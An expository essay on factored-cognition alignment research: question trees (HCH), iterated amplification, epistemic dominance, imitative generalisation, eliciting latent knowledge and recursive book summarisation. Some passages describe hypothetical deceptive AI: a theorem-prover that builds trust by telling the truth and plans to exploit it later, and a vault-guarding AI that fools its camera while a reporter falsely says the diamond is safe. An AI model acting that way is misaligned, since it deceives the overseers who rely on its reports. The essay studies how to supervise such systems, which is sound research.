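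### Algorithmic tasks for a trained model

The trees of people failed mostly because they were slow and made mistakes. In 2018, Christiano and colleagues avoided both problems by using a program to divide the questions and a neural network to answer them. Besides the repeated shuffle described earlier, their tasks included evaluating a chain of definitions, adding up selected values of a function, finding the marked member of a group of connected points, and finding the shortest route through a network.

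The task of adding up values shows how the model learned about something that no single step covered. A function gives each of the 64 strings of six binary digits the value −1, 0 or 1. The model has to find the sum of the values for all strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, which matches 16 strings because each star can be either digit. The program that divides the question gets the sums for 00\*1\*\* and 01\*1\*\* and adds them. If no stars remain, it looks up the value of that one string.

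The model first learns the answers for patterns without stars. The program can then use them to correctly answer patterns with one star, then two. Eventually, the model can add up all 64 values directly, though the program never read more than one value at a time and nobody gave the model a correct sum to learn from.

Finding a route is harder to divide, because the right place to cut the route isn't known in advance. The network has 64 points and 128 one-way links. To choose the first step towards a destination, the program compares a point that the model suggests with another suggestion or a random neighbour. It uses the model to estimate how far each one is from the destination and keeps the closer one. As the model's distance estimates improve, so do its suggestions, which then lead to better estimates.

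In these examples, a system learned to answer questions about a whole that its teacher saw only in pieces. But Christiano and colleagues supplied the method for dividing questions, which already contained the idea of distance and a way to compare routes. The model also received every fact about the network at once, whereas a worker in a question tree sees only a few. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for distillation than for the claim that short-lived workers can discover a concept.

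Ought tried to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to divide questions into parts. For example, to find how many cells there are in a certain tiny frog, a good division asks for the volume of the frog and the volume of a cell. The model's steps matched those of people only 15% of the time. On another set of questions, a system based on GPT-2 answered about 30% correctly by splitting each question, searching the web for the parts and combining the results. Ought called these results weak initial evidence that such training might be promising.

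### What a failure would show

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, didn't expect a small group of people who had not read a textbook to solve its hard exercises without extra tricks. He doubted that Ought had expected it either, since Ought had discussed early on how to get larger trees. One way was to store people's decisions and reuse them automatically, and another was to train models to make those decisions.

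Ought's plans support him. In July 2018, Ought still planned to delay extensive experiments until its software could reuse stored answers, though it thought it should already have tried some basic ones with several people. The software for the relay and the SAT questions could not reuse answers this way. The trees were also tiny. If the participants had spent all 50 hours of the seven sessions on 90-second tasks, they would have completed 2,000 tasks, whereas Ought's earlier example of a ten-level tree needed 88,573 workers.

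When a task follows a fixed procedure, reusing stored answers can greatly reduce the work people have to do. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, tested this with the lambda calculus, a small formal language that can express any computation. He answered by hand the questions needed to evaluate two short expressions, and the software could then reuse his answers to evaluate every other expression in the language without him. However, Elkins already knew a procedure for evaluating expressions, and nobody has a similar one for understanding a new chapter of mathematics.

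Shah also explained why Ought would choose a task that it might well fail. Success on a very hard task would help to show that a safe system could be built this way, but only failure on an easier task could show that the approach was hopeless.

When asked, Shah agreed that his view implied amplification could work even if nobody could ever demonstrate it with people who have limited time and haven't read the book. This makes the hypothesis very hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on the size of the tree. The failures of small trees are therefore weak evidence against large ones, and a belief in large trees has to rest on something other than experiments with small ones.

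Researchers can instead look for trends among trees small enough to test. If dividing a task helps, a somewhat larger tree should do somewhat better. Ought wanted to show this, but found no clear improvement when it moved from quotations to longer arguments. Researchers can also measure how much more work a tree needs than one person, and how that ratio changes as the problems get harder.

Before the relay began, Shah predicted that one hard problem would take the relay more than 50 times as long as it would take him, or at least 1,500 players at ten minutes each. He thought a 45-minute problem was much more feasible, perhaps because the fifth player would read the problem, ignore the notes and see the solution. Goldhaber and Evans did not rigorously compare the relay with people working alone, so the relay could not confirm his ratio.

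Small tree size has become a weaker excuse since then. The Towers of Hanoi experiment used more than a million calls to a language model, so researchers can now build far larger trees than Ought could fill with people.

### Companies as evidence

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought nobody needed to wait for larger experiments. In a 2022 post, he argued that companies constantly try to divide intellectual work and mostly do it badly, and he called HCH an "infinite bureaucracy". He described the post as a deliberately one-sided, uncharitable rant and said his considered opinions were usually kinder.

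He argues that anyone who could reliably divide new problems into independent parts would make a great deal of money, and that people have been trying for centuries. If they still struggle, good divisions must be hard to find. Question trees could make powerful AI safe only if they worked on the large majority of intellectual problems, so regular failures in ordinary companies would be enough to rule them out.

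Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who needs a lawyer's help to write a contract. The owner doesn't know the law, and the lawyer doesn't know the business. Wentworth expected an owner with legal training to write a much better contract than the two of them together. He had seen the same thing with software, where a designer who could program did far better than a designer working with a programmer.

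A commenter with experience of engineering teams explained why this happens. A team of ten can design a better device than any member could alone, but only because they constantly explain things to one another and end up with largely the same understanding of the device. Sometimes the best solution to a problem with a laser is to change an algorithm, and only someone who knows about both will see this. The commenter thought the project would collapse if the ten people were replaced with 100 who each spent a tenth of the time. In the transit design described earlier, one worker reads about the tunnel and another reads about the trains, so both could miss a solution that requires knowing about both.

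Wentworth also cited the relay, in which a participant had told him that the notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore them and solve the whole problem in a single turn. If so, some of the successes are not evidence that dividing the work helps. But Goldhaber and Evans describe at least one problem on which players quickly built on one another's code, and they thought experienced teams might do better.

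Wentworth's evidence comes mainly from his own working life, and he compares a pair of specialists with an imaginary person who has the skills of both. Iterated amplification has to meet a lower standard in each round. Christiano and colleagues point out that a group of copies needs to do only slightly better than one copy, however wasteful the group is, because the next model can learn from the improvement. These small gains would still have to continue for many rounds. Workers in a tree also lack the years that people in companies have to learn what their colleagues know.

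### Copies of one person

Christiano and colleagues had also noted that copies of a model have no office politics or conflicting preferences. Wei Dai, though sceptical of HCH, made a similar point against Wentworth. Economic theories of why large firms exist and why markets work badly assume that people have different interests, and without that assumption most of the inefficiency in those theories disappears. A tree of copies would also have almost unlimited free labour for coordination, which companies have to pay for.

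Wentworth replied that he had worked at companies of about 20 people who broadly shared the same goals and still had a lot of trouble coordinating. He thought the harder part was credit assignment, or working out whose contribution helped and whose did harm. Economists usually treat this as an incentive problem, but even a group in which nobody would lie about contributions still needs the information.

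Another commenter described a shared house during the COVID-19 pandemic. The housemates trusted one another to report honestly how much risk they took, but spent hours each week negotiating rules. They then agreed that anyone could do anything if they paid the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection. The arguments largely stopped, because each person could now see from the price how much a risk would harm the others, which they had needed to know despite trusting one another.

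Wei Dai accepted that collecting information can take a lot of effort even among people with the same goals, but said that conflicting interests make the problem worse by giving people reasons to distort the information. The effort alone might not matter much for a tree with unlimited free labour, so he still wanted to know why shared goals and free labour together would not be enough.

In a separate discussion of HCH, Wentworth had argued that some of this work cannot be delegated, because someone who can't tell a real expert from a convincing fraud also can't tell who is qualified to judge experts, and asking more people repeats the problem. A defender of HCH replied that it could spend more than 99% of its effort on guarding against mistakes, with many teams trying different approaches and criticising one another. Wentworth answered that the person at the top would still have to recognise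 when those teams had overlooked something.

The relay gives Wentworth some support. All 41 players on the longest problem wanted the right answer, but none found the faulty line. A tree that receives a complaint about a bad translation has the same difficulty on a much larger scale. But the players were strangers with different abilities and no agreed method, so the relay doesn't test what Wei Dai had in mind.

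Wentworth saw a further danger in large trees of well-meaning people. A worker far down the tree might ignore the question and reply that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the message is persuasive, the next worker may pass it on, whether or not it is true. Among billions of replies, the ones that reach the top could be the most persuasive. Christiano had listed this problem as unsolved in 2018.

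Shah thought that copies had another advantage. A company has to train every employee in its procedures, whereas developers need to teach only one model and then copy it, so the copies can work together in a far more elaborate way. He added that after 100 rounds of amplification with two subquestions each, the model would approximate a group of 2<sup>100</sup> workers, and no company is comparable in size. Wentworth was unimpressed by the number because organisations seem to get worse as they grow.

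But he accepted the point about procedures, and said that testing elaborate ones on people should be a high priority if the approach depended on them. By then Ought was building tools for language models instead. In September 2022, it released a software library and a tutorial for writing programs that split a task into many separate calls to a model.

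## Intuition, and knowledge found by search, 2019–2021

While Ought ran its experiments, Christiano worked on what a tree of any size would have to know to supervise a trained model that gives excellent answers for reasons nobody can state.

### What epistemic dominance requires

The standard that Christiano proposed in *Towards formalizing universality* is epistemic dominance. Roughly, a tree dominates a computation if an observer who heard from both would always go by the tree. The exact definition uses three sets of estimates: the observer's, written 𝔼, the tree's, 𝔼<sub>1</sub>, and the computation's, 𝔼<sub>2</sub>. The tree dominates if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple fact Φ about 𝔼<sub>1</sub> and 𝔼<sub>2</sub>,

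𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼<sub>1</sub>[X] | Φ].

The left side is the value the observer expects X to have after learning Φ. The right side is the estimate the observer then expects from the tree. Suppose X is the share of trains that will run late in a proposed transit system. The tree estimates 5%, a trained model estimates 30%, and the observer learns both figures. If the tree dominates, the observer expects about 5%. If the observer had reason to move even slightly towards 30%, the model's estimate would have to contain information missing from the tree's.

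Anyone can find out the tree's estimates by asking it. Most computations don't answer questions, so people have to ascribe beliefs to them. They might interpret a chess program as trying to win and infer what it "believes" about the rules, or interpret it as imitating a human player and infer what it "believes" about people. The tree's estimates have to be better than the beliefs produced by any reasonable interpretation. Christiano had no exact definition of "reasonable", but his main condition was that the hard thinking must happen in the computation rather than in the interpretation.

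Christiano didn't require the tree to be more accurate on every question, because even a much better informed system sometimes loses to a lucky guess. Dominance therefore depends on what the observer expects, and a tree fails the test if the observer knows even one fact that it lacks. This is awkward for low-bandwidth workers, who can't use the tacit skills that people apply to whole sentences. Christiano considered judging such a tree from an equally limited point of view. He thought people should be fairly happy with an AI that looks safe to somebody who knows little chemistry, even though it might cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen. One commenter saw no reason to trust a limited point of view over one's own. Christiano replied that a better definition would avoid the issue.

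No tree of fixed size can dominate every computation, because someone can always build a larger one. Christiano therefore let the tree's budget grow with the computation. He assumed that a tree with budget kN dominates any computation that a tree could simulate with budget N, where k is a fairly small constant. If k is 10 and workers need a million steps to simulate a model, ten million steps must be enough for them to learn all the relevant knowledge in the model. Workers who run a program using Rule 110 reproduce its output without learning why it is right, so they must gain that understanding in the other nine million steps.

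Christiano based his hope that this is possible on examples in which a computation searches for a program that fits past data and then applies it to new cases. If the program derives its predictions from explicit premises, a tree with the same data can evaluate those premises and reach similar conclusions. A harder example is a program that simulates every atom in a room containing two people, Alice and Bob. Anything the simulation implies about Alice's plans is implicit in the positions of atoms. The tree would have to search for a "bridging" hypothesis that connects atoms with people, and test it by whether it explains other facts about people. Christiano hoped that this search would take little more computation than the search that found the program, since a simulation that predicts human behaviour must already encode part of the connection.

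Other programs might work in ways that have no familiar interpretation, for example by adjusting a large table of numbers. Christiano thought a careful reasoner could probably learn to interpret these too, but he called the discussion speculative. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work" than about programs somebody had designed for a reason.

### Ramanujan's continued fraction

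In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* (2019), Alex Zhu retells a story about the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a human example of reasoning that just works. Ramanujan was given a puzzle about a street whose houses are numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of house x have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the task is to find n and x. Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction (a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction, and so on) that solved the puzzle for streets of any length. He said that he knew at once the answer was a continued fraction, and that when he asked himself which one, the answer came to his mind.

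Some algebra shows why his answer works. The two sums are equal when x² = n(n + 1)/2, which can be rearranged as

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1.

The fraction (2n + 1)/(2x) must therefore be very close to the square root of 2. Taking more terms of the continued fraction 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)) gives better approximations to that root: 3/2, 7/5, 17/12, 41/29, 99/70, 239/169, 577/408 and so on. Every other one, starting with 3/2, satisfies the equation. The fraction 577/408 gives 2n + 1 = 577 and 2x = 408, so the street has 288 houses and the house is number 204.

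Workers who know only arithmetic can check this. The numbers from 1 to 203 add up to 20,706, and so do the numbers from 205 to 288. A tree could find the house without any insight by trying all 451 possible street lengths, but that search would not lead anyone to think of a continued fraction. Once somebody had suggested the pattern, the tree could also prove that it continues. If p/q satisfies the equation, the next fraction that does so is (3p + 4q)/(2p + 3q), and multiplying out shows that p² − 2q² stays the same.

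Ramanujan left about 3,900 results, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of them. Zhu accepted that explicit steps are good enough to verify such results, but he doubted that they could reproduce the intuitions behind them. He knew of no later mathematician who had reasoned in the same style. Zhu thought that if an AI theorem-prover worked the way Ramanujan did, a tree would have to match those intuitions to dominate it, though he said he might have misunderstood the requirement.

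The street puzzle is a weak test, because a worker who turned it into an equation could look up how to solve it with continued fractions, a method mathematicians had long known. Ramanujan's work on subjects that had no literature is a better test. There the tree would face the same problem as Yudkowsky's workers, who have to recognise a useful idea before anyone has shown what it is for.

### The cost of finding out why something works

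Wei Dai thought that a tree would probably have to reverse-engineer the theorem-prover. Workers would learn how it works and why its methods succeed, then reason the same way. He found this plausible but didn't see why it should be quick. The workers might have to untangle a convoluted algorithm and develop new theory to explain it, such as a theory of how confident to be in an unproved mathematical statement.

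The cost might therefore grow much faster than the size of the computation. If understanding a computation of size N takes N² steps, a tree needs 1,000 times the original budget when N is 1,000, and a million times when N is a million. No constant k is large enough for every case. Wei Dai thought the cost could grow even faster than any fixed power of N.

One commenter described a weaker rule that avoids the problem. The tree would reject any computation it couldn't understand within kN steps and rely only on the rest. The rule would protect the user, but the tree would probably reject a theorem-prover with Ramanujan's talent, so the developers would lose the abilities they wanted. The commenter didn't think Christiano was defending this version.

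Wei Dai saw a similar problem for iterated amplification as a whole. If an overseer understands everything the model does, training amounts to programming the model by hand through many small adjustments. Programmers already have faster ways to write programs, and even those can't compete with machine learning without that restriction. In March 2019, after nobody had confirmed or denied these guesses, he asked publicly what was wrong with them.

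### Trusting an intuition because it works

Christiano answered that a tree may use an intuition simply "because it works". Suppose workers have checked 1,000 of the theorem-prover's claims against proofs, and all were true. A worker can then trust the prover's next claim because of that record, without knowing where the claim came from. On this view, Zhu asked for too much when he expected the tree to reproduce the intuitions.

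The tree can sometimes extend this trust to claims that nobody can check. Suppose that, before seeing the record, workers gave a 10% probability to the hypothesis that the prover's claims are always true, and 0.1% to the hypothesis that they are true only where somebody can check them. The 1,000 successes are equally likely under both hypotheses, so the first is still a hundred times as probable as the second.

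But a prover that tells the truth now to gain people's trust, and plans to exploit it later, would produce the same record. No number of correct theorems can rule this out, so the tree has to know what is going on inside the prover. The same applies if the intuition behind a theorem also implies other facts that no past data could confirm. Christiano admitted that the definition was still fuzzy here and called this one of the most important places to make it more precise.

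His answer reduces the amount of reverse engineering needed, perhaps by a lot. A tree can treat much of a successful reasoner as a reliable instrument and reverse-engineer only the parts that can't be trusted on the basis of a good record. But those parts include any hidden plans, which a supervisor most needs to understand, and he gives no limit on how much work it would take to understand them.

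### Steps that nobody can inspect

Christiano's answer allows a tree to borrow intuition from a model. In *Intuition*, Rafael Harth, a writer on factored cognition, discusses whether a tree could develop any of its own. He argues that intuition is not a special way of thinking. In his view, people use the word when they can't explain a result afterwards, and it doesn't indicate how they reached that result. People catch a ball without knowing how they predict its path, and most adults get 40 for 8 times 5 without being aware of any calculation. A mathematician may feel that a conjecture is true and find a proof two minutes later, but the proof can't be the reason for the earlier feeling.

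Harth concludes that if there is only one way of thinking, then nearly all the steps in it are hidden, so removing the mystery does not help factored cognition. He calls the smallest steps that a person is aware of "primitives", a term he takes from another researcher. A primitive may involve a great deal of computation, but the person notices only the result. For many computer scientists, "2 to the power of 10 is 1,024" is one step, while other people have to keep doubling. A chess master has primitives for judging a position at a glance, and Ramanujan had one for coming up with possible solutions to a whole class of problems.

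Even in HCH, each worker has to use the answers that come back, and nobody can split up that last step. A tree therefore has to rely on its workers' existing primitives or help them develop new ones. New primitives come mainly from talent and from seeing many examples. Harth mentions the popular figure of 10,000 hours to master a field, which he doubts is literally true. At 15 minutes each, 40,000 workers would put in that much time, but each would take the benefit of their short practice away when they left. Yudkowsky's workers would do slightly better, because the same total would be split among 1,250 workers who each practised for an eight-hour day.

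Harth grants that workers form some new primitives even in a short time, since all learning probably involves this. Developers can also choose an expert as the person in HCH, so that the tree starts with a good set of primitives, though it still can't add much to it. On this account, a tree of chess masters could analyse a position very deeply, but a tree of beginners could not develop a master's intuition.

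This applies most clearly to HCH, in which the person never changes, whereas distillation changes the helpers. For example, once the model in Christiano and colleagues' experiment had learned to add up 64 values directly, another tree could have used that sum as a single step. But distillation can only speed up judgments that the tree already makes correctly, so it doesn't help with a master's judgment that nobody can break down.

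### Learning by hiding detail

Elsewhere, Harth gives a more encouraging account of learning. He says that solving a subproblem differs from thinking about a problem for an hour because a subproblem has a short solution. After an hour's thought about a chess position, a player has many half-finished ideas that no brief message could convey. But a player who considers only whether to move the bishop to a certain square may conclude that the move is terrible. Workers in a tree can give only short answers, and a conclusion like this fits easily in one.

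Harth compares this to a software project of 900,000 lines. Harth thinks an estimate based on an amateur's rate of 50 correct lines an hour would be too low by a factor of at least 20, because every line becomes harder to write as the program grows. That estimate would be 18,000 hours, or six weeks for 100 such programmers working 30 hours a week. If the project splits into three parts with simple connections between them, each team needs to know only its own 300,000 lines and a short description of how the other parts behave, which leaves out nearly all of their complexity.

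Harth believes people learn in much the same way. A new concept seems complicated at first because the learner has to keep all its parts in mind. Once the learner organises the parts into levels, each level looks simple and hides the detail below it. Harth doesn't claim that all learning works like this, but he concludes that learning well and building a good question tree both involve looking for subproblems with the shortest possible solutions.

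If a concept has a short description, one worker's effort can save thousands of others from repeating it. The rules for the derivative, for example, fit on a few lines. A chess master's judgment may have no comparably short description. If the shortest text that would let a newcomer judge positions as well as the master fits on a page, the tree can store and use it. But if that text is longer than anyone can read, hiding the details doesn't help until somebody finds a better way to organise them.

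Someone also has to find the organisation. Harth acknowledges that working out how to divide a program is part of the work of writing it, but his account doesn't explain how workers would discover the right levels for a subject they don't know.

### Letting a search write the notes

In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed leaving that discovery to a machine. A search tries an enormous number of texts, and people judge only how believable each text is and what it implies about one example at a time. This produces externalized knowledge that no worker had to think of.

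He started from a weakness of ordinary machine learning. Developers can train a neural network on past data and use it to make predictions about new cases that differ from that data, but many rules may fit the past data equally well. Which one the network learns depends on details of the training method, and it may not be the rule a sensible person would choose.

When there is little data, a person can study all of it and make the predictions. If there are too many new cases, people can predict a random sample and a model can learn to imitate those predictions. Billions of past examples are harder to handle because nobody could study them all, so Christiano gives the person a few pages of background, z, to accept as true. For a forecasting task, z might contain methods for extending trends, a few important assumptions and estimates of key quantities.

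The search looks for the z with the highest value of

log P<sub>H</sub>(z) + Σ<sub>i</sub> log P<sub>H</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z).

Here P<sub>H</sub>(z) is the probability that people give to the text z before they see the data. Each x<sub>i</sub> is a past case and y<sub>i</sub> is its outcome, so P<sub>H</sub>(y<sub>i</sub> | x<sub>i</sub>, z) is the probability that people who accept z would give to that outcome. Σ<sub>i</sub> adds up the logarithms for all past cases. A text therefore scores well if people find it plausible and it helps them predict what happened.

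Suppose the data consists of 20 past transit projects, each of which succeeded or failed, and the search compares three texts. One blames failures on size, which most people would find believable. Another blames a particular track layout, which sounds odd at first. The third simply lists which projects failed. There are about a million possible lists of 20 outcomes, so without seeing the data nobody has reason to give any one list a probability above about one in a million. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

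| Text z | Probability before seeing the data | Probability given to each actual outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large projects fail | 10% | 60% | −12.5 |
| Projects with this layout fail | 0.1% | 90% | −9.0 |
| A list of all 20 outcomes | At most one in a million | 100% | At most −13.9 |

The text about the layout scores highest. People thought it a hundred times less likely than the text about size, but it makes each outcome 1.5 times as probable as that text does, which over 20 projects multiplies to 1.5<sup>20</sup>, or about 3,300. It overtakes the text about size at the twelfth project. The list matches every past outcome but scores lower because people had no reason to expect it, and it would be useless for predicting the next project.

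In this example, the tree ends up with a fact that no worker noticed and that a trained model might have found. Each worker judges only one of the 20 projects, and the tree compares them by summing the results, so no worker has to look at them all together. This matters for the problem of inventing calculus, in which a single worker needed to see several calculations side by side.

### Huskies on snow

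Beth Barnes, who worked on the idea with Christiano at OpenAI, renamed it imitative generalisation and explained it with photographs of dogs in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021). The people labelling the photographs know what dogs are but can't identify every breed. Every husky in their labelled photographs happens to be standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled photographs are on grass. A network trained on the labelled photographs may learn that white pixels in the lower half of an image mean "husky". That rule fits the labelled data as well as the rule that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, but it fails when the husky is on grass.

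In Barnes's method, people rate how plausible various sets of instructions are. They also look at single photographs and estimate how likely each label is if a given set of instructions is correct. Nobody could do this for every set the search tries, so two models learn to predict people's judgments, and the search uses those predictions to look for the best instructions. As the search moves on to new kinds of instructions, people rate some of those too, and the developers update the models. In practice, people would usually compare two possibilities instead of giving exact probabilities.

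Both rules about huskies explain the labelled photographs equally well, so people's prior judgment decides between them. People know that breed depends on the animal, not the ground it stands on, so the search returns the description of a wolf-like dog. People use this description to label a sample of the new photographs, and a final model learns to imitate them and labels the rest. Each model is used only on material like its training examples, and people handle the change from snowy backgrounds to grassy ones.

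In the discussion of *Learning the prior*, one commenter imagined a final model that gives a disastrous answer so rarely that it never does so during training. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality and that rare failures need another remedy. He also expected the models to remain vulnerable to images altered to fool them.

In the dog example, people who needed to know the breeds could buy a guide or study the labelled photographs themselves. Barnes notes that the method is worth the trouble only when the relationship is too complicated for people to work out from the examples.

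### When the text is too long to read

A few pages can't hold everything a large model has learned, so Christiano suggested that z could become a library of facts and rules of thumb. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 33,000 working years to finish a trillion-word library, so a tree of workers would consult it instead. To predict one outcome, a worker might ask which parts of the library apply and pass those parts to other workers. Christiano also considered having two models argue about the prediction and quote short passages in support, so that a human judge would need to understand almost nothing else in z.

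Another model could produce any word of the library on request, so nobody would have to write it all out. Christiano thought that one long string of words would be unworkable, and preferred a structure in which each complicated object leads to slightly simpler ones, until a person can read them directly. This is close to the tree of short messages with pointers described earlier, except that a search fills in the messages. He later moved away from a model that produces everything, and came to think that z should reflect the structure of the trained network itself.

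The sum over past cases is easy to divide because each case stands alone, but the probability of the library is not. One commenter on the proposal pointed out that the library's claims may interact in complicated ways, so a tree can't judge the whole by judging each claim separately and combining the results. In the transit design, for instance, the trains and the tunnel each look plausible until someone compares them. Someone replied that workers might only need to judge whether a change makes the library more or less plausible. This is easier, but a worker still has to know which distant passages the change affects.

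Christiano also conceded that reading is not the same as practice. In the simple version, predictions would be worse even than those of a person who had spent years working with the data. He proposed getting past this limit with a richer z and a tree to consult it. Harth described the same limit. A worker who reads z for the first time has a chess master's conclusions but none of the master's primitives.

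### Text with parts of a network in it

Barnes thought the biggest problem with text was that some knowledge may be impossible to put into words at a reasonable length. She expected people to learn to recognise dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions. Pictures could help with dogs, but nobody knows what would help a person understand instructions about how proteins fold. Searching through texts is also hard, because a sentence has no gradient to follow.

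Barnes suggested letting z include a neural network, with notes that explain its parts. The notes might describe one neuron as responding to dogs' ears and the final neuron as indicating a husky. She imagined a blind person who has to label the photographs. With text alone, this person would have to calculate where the edges are from the brightness of every pixel. With the annotated network, they could learn that it had detected pointed ears, a tail and a fluffy coat, and use those features to choose a label.

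Workers could use the parts of such a network as primitives. A worker who could never learn to recognize dogs intuitively could still check whether the network had detected a pointed ear. This offers a way around Harth's objection that short-lived workers can't develop primitives of their own.

This approach depends on correct notes. Someone could label the part that detects snow as the husky detector, and the network would do equally well on the old photographs. People would have to notice from the network's structure that "husky" could fire without any sign of ears, tail or fur, and rate the note as implausible. Barnes didn't know whether notes could make a network clear enough for people to use everything it has learned, but she had one encouraging example. OpenAI had published a collection of images showing what the parts of several vision networks respond to, and the team that made it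 learned a lot about how to tell dog breeds apart by looking through the images.

### Gradient descent and science

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask what would still go wrong if question trees and imitative generalisation had no other flaws. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A trained model predicts what the vault's camera will show after any series of actions, and the AI chooses actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of these actions would let a thief take the diamond while the camera still showed it. To predict such footage, the model must in some sense contain the information that the camera is no longer reliable. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to train a second model, called a reporter, to reveal this information when someone asks.

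People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the right answer. They could use question trees or similar methods to learn more about the world until they understood even the subtlest tricks. Christiano, Cotra and Xu use "doing science" to mean all the ordinary ways people improve their understanding, including reading, arguing and experimenting. They assume that AI assistants make this much faster and are honest about what they find.

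Even then, they argue, gradient descent might acquire some kinds of knowledge with less effort. It keeps any small change to a network that improves its predictions, whether or not the change makes sense to anyone. Science, in their use of the word, consists of changes that people understand. They see no reason to expect the two processes to find the same knowledge with the same effort. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Training a stronger version might take far less effort than training a model that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. In an extreme case, neural networks would become the best available account of biology, and people would know nothing about them except that they predict well.

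The vault AI could then exploit a fact unknown to science, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory under conditions that look harmless. A reporter that had learned to answer as the best-informed people would could report that the diamond was safe.

This argument concerns what might happen, and nobody had measured the two amounts of computation it compares. Christiano, Cotra and Xu deliberately look for the worst case, so they reject a method if they find one plausible way it could fail. They grant that somebody might yet show that groups of people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can. They also require a solution to use only slightly more computation than training the unsafe system.

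*Surprised by ELK report's counterexample to Debate, IDA* (2022) notes that the objection is therefore about cost and doesn't reveal a flaw in a tree's reasoning. A careful owner could pay for a reporter with enough computation to keep up with the vault AI, or use debates between AI systems to choose the vault's actions. The owner of a large diamond might gladly pay five times as much for a vault that works. The post accepts that developers racing to build powerful AI would be less willing to pay extra. The question of how much more they would have to pay is another form of Wei Dai's question about k. They might be able to afford a factor of five, but not a factor that keeps growing with the size of the model.

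Imitative generalisation is meant to reduce this burden, since a search makes the discoveries and people only have to use them. But a text or network found this way may describe the world in unfamiliar terms. People hope that it will add knowledge about transistors while leaving their ideas of diamonds and thieves unchanged. In the worst case, the description that predicts best has no part that corresponds to a diamond. A worker could then use it to predict every frame of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was there.

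Christiano, Cotra and Xu compared this to receiving the program that runs the universe, along with a computer powerful enough to run it. Working out the program through science might have taken tens of thousands of years. People who could watch it run might need only a few years to match its parts to everyday things, because the right match could be obvious once somebody had found it. But the three researchers wanted to know how people would recognise the right match in any model they received, and they had no general answer.

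If a tree's written knowledge remains poorer than the model's, people using the tree have few options. A comment on *Notes on Learning the Prior*, a later discussion of Christiano's proposal, describes two. The written knowledge might be close enough to the model's that safety margins cover the difference. Otherwise, developers would need a way to restrict the model to acting on what people can read. The vault AI would then have to give up every plan that relied on the unexplained effect in transistors, including any that would have protected the diamond.

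## Reading more than any one worker can hold, 2021–2026

Even an easy text can be hard for a tree to understand, because no worker can read all of it. Novels are a good test because a person can read the whole book and check what the tree missed. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, including Christiano, trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarize novels.

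### Summaries of summaries

The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,500 words, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words. A fixed program therefore cut each book into about 200 passages of roughly 600 tokens, and the model summarized each passage in at most 128 tokens. The program then joined these summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and the model summarized each group. This continued, usually for four rounds, until a single summary of at most 384 tokens remained.

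People supervised one step at a time. They wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and compared each summary only with the text the model had received for that step. A person needed more than 12 hours to read a whole book and another hour to summarize it, over 50 times as long as one of these steps.

For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended. With older books, the model could draw on its training instead of what the tree had read. When the researchers renamed the characters in a Harry Potter book, the model still wrote "Voldemort". Two people read each book, wrote summaries, and rated each other's and the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and more than 15% received a 5. Some human summaries scored no higher, but on average people did much better.

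### What the summaries lost

The summaries often read like lists of events. Readers complained most about confusion between characters. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

Some errors arose because a worker saw too little of the text. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model reported a marriage proposal. A supervisor can trace this kind of error through the tree to the passage that caused it. An omission is harder to find because nothing in the final summary points to it.

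Any short summary has to omit nearly everything, and the final summary here has at most 384 tokens for 200 passages, or fewer than two per passage. The workers at the bottom of the tree have to decide what to omit before anyone knows what will matter, whereas a person who summarizes a book after finishing it knows how it ends. Wu and colleagues give mysteries as an example of books in which early details prove important only later.

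Suppose a mystery novel is split into 60 passages of 500 words, and a different worker summarizes each one. In passage 3, the gardener looks at the watch on his right wrist. In passage 47, a doctor concludes that the killer was left-handed. Many left-handed people wear their watch on the right wrist, so a reader who remembers passage 3 will suspect the gardener. But the worker who summarized passage 3 had no reason to mention the watch, and the worker on passage 47 doesn't know about it.

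The tree could show every pair of passages to a fresh worker, which takes 60 × 59 / 2 = 1,770 questions, but this may miss conclusions that depend on three passages. If we learn in passage 20 that the gardener has broken his left wrist, the watch is not evidence, and only a worker who sees all three passages can tell. Checking every group of three takes 60 × 59 × 58 / 6 = 34,220 questions. At 250 words a minute, one person can read the whole novel in two hours, while workers need 118 hours to read all the pairs and 3,422 hours for all the triples. Language models read much faster, so checking every pair may be practical. But 200 passages make 1,313,400 triples, and some conclusions depend on ten passages or more.

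### Carrying notes forward and going back

One remedy is to give each worker a running summary of what came before. Wu and colleagues did this, adding as many earlier summaries as would fit, and found in early tests that it helped the model. The worker on passage 47 can then learn who the doctor is. But like any chain of notes, the running summary omits the watch unless an earlier worker wrote it down.

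The tree can also go back to the text. Once one worker has read that the killer was left-handed, workers can check each of the other 59 passages for anyone who might be left-handed. The worker on passage 3 now has a reason to report the watch, which a search for the word "left-handed" would have missed. This takes 59 questions instead of 1,770, because each passage is checked for one known clue rather than compared with every other passage.

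Wu and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale. They attached a question about the book to every step and ran the whole tree again. They judged that this answered 29 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. Many of the questions seemed to be about a different book from the one supplied, so both figures may be too low. The method takes a lot of compute because the tree has to reread the book for each question.

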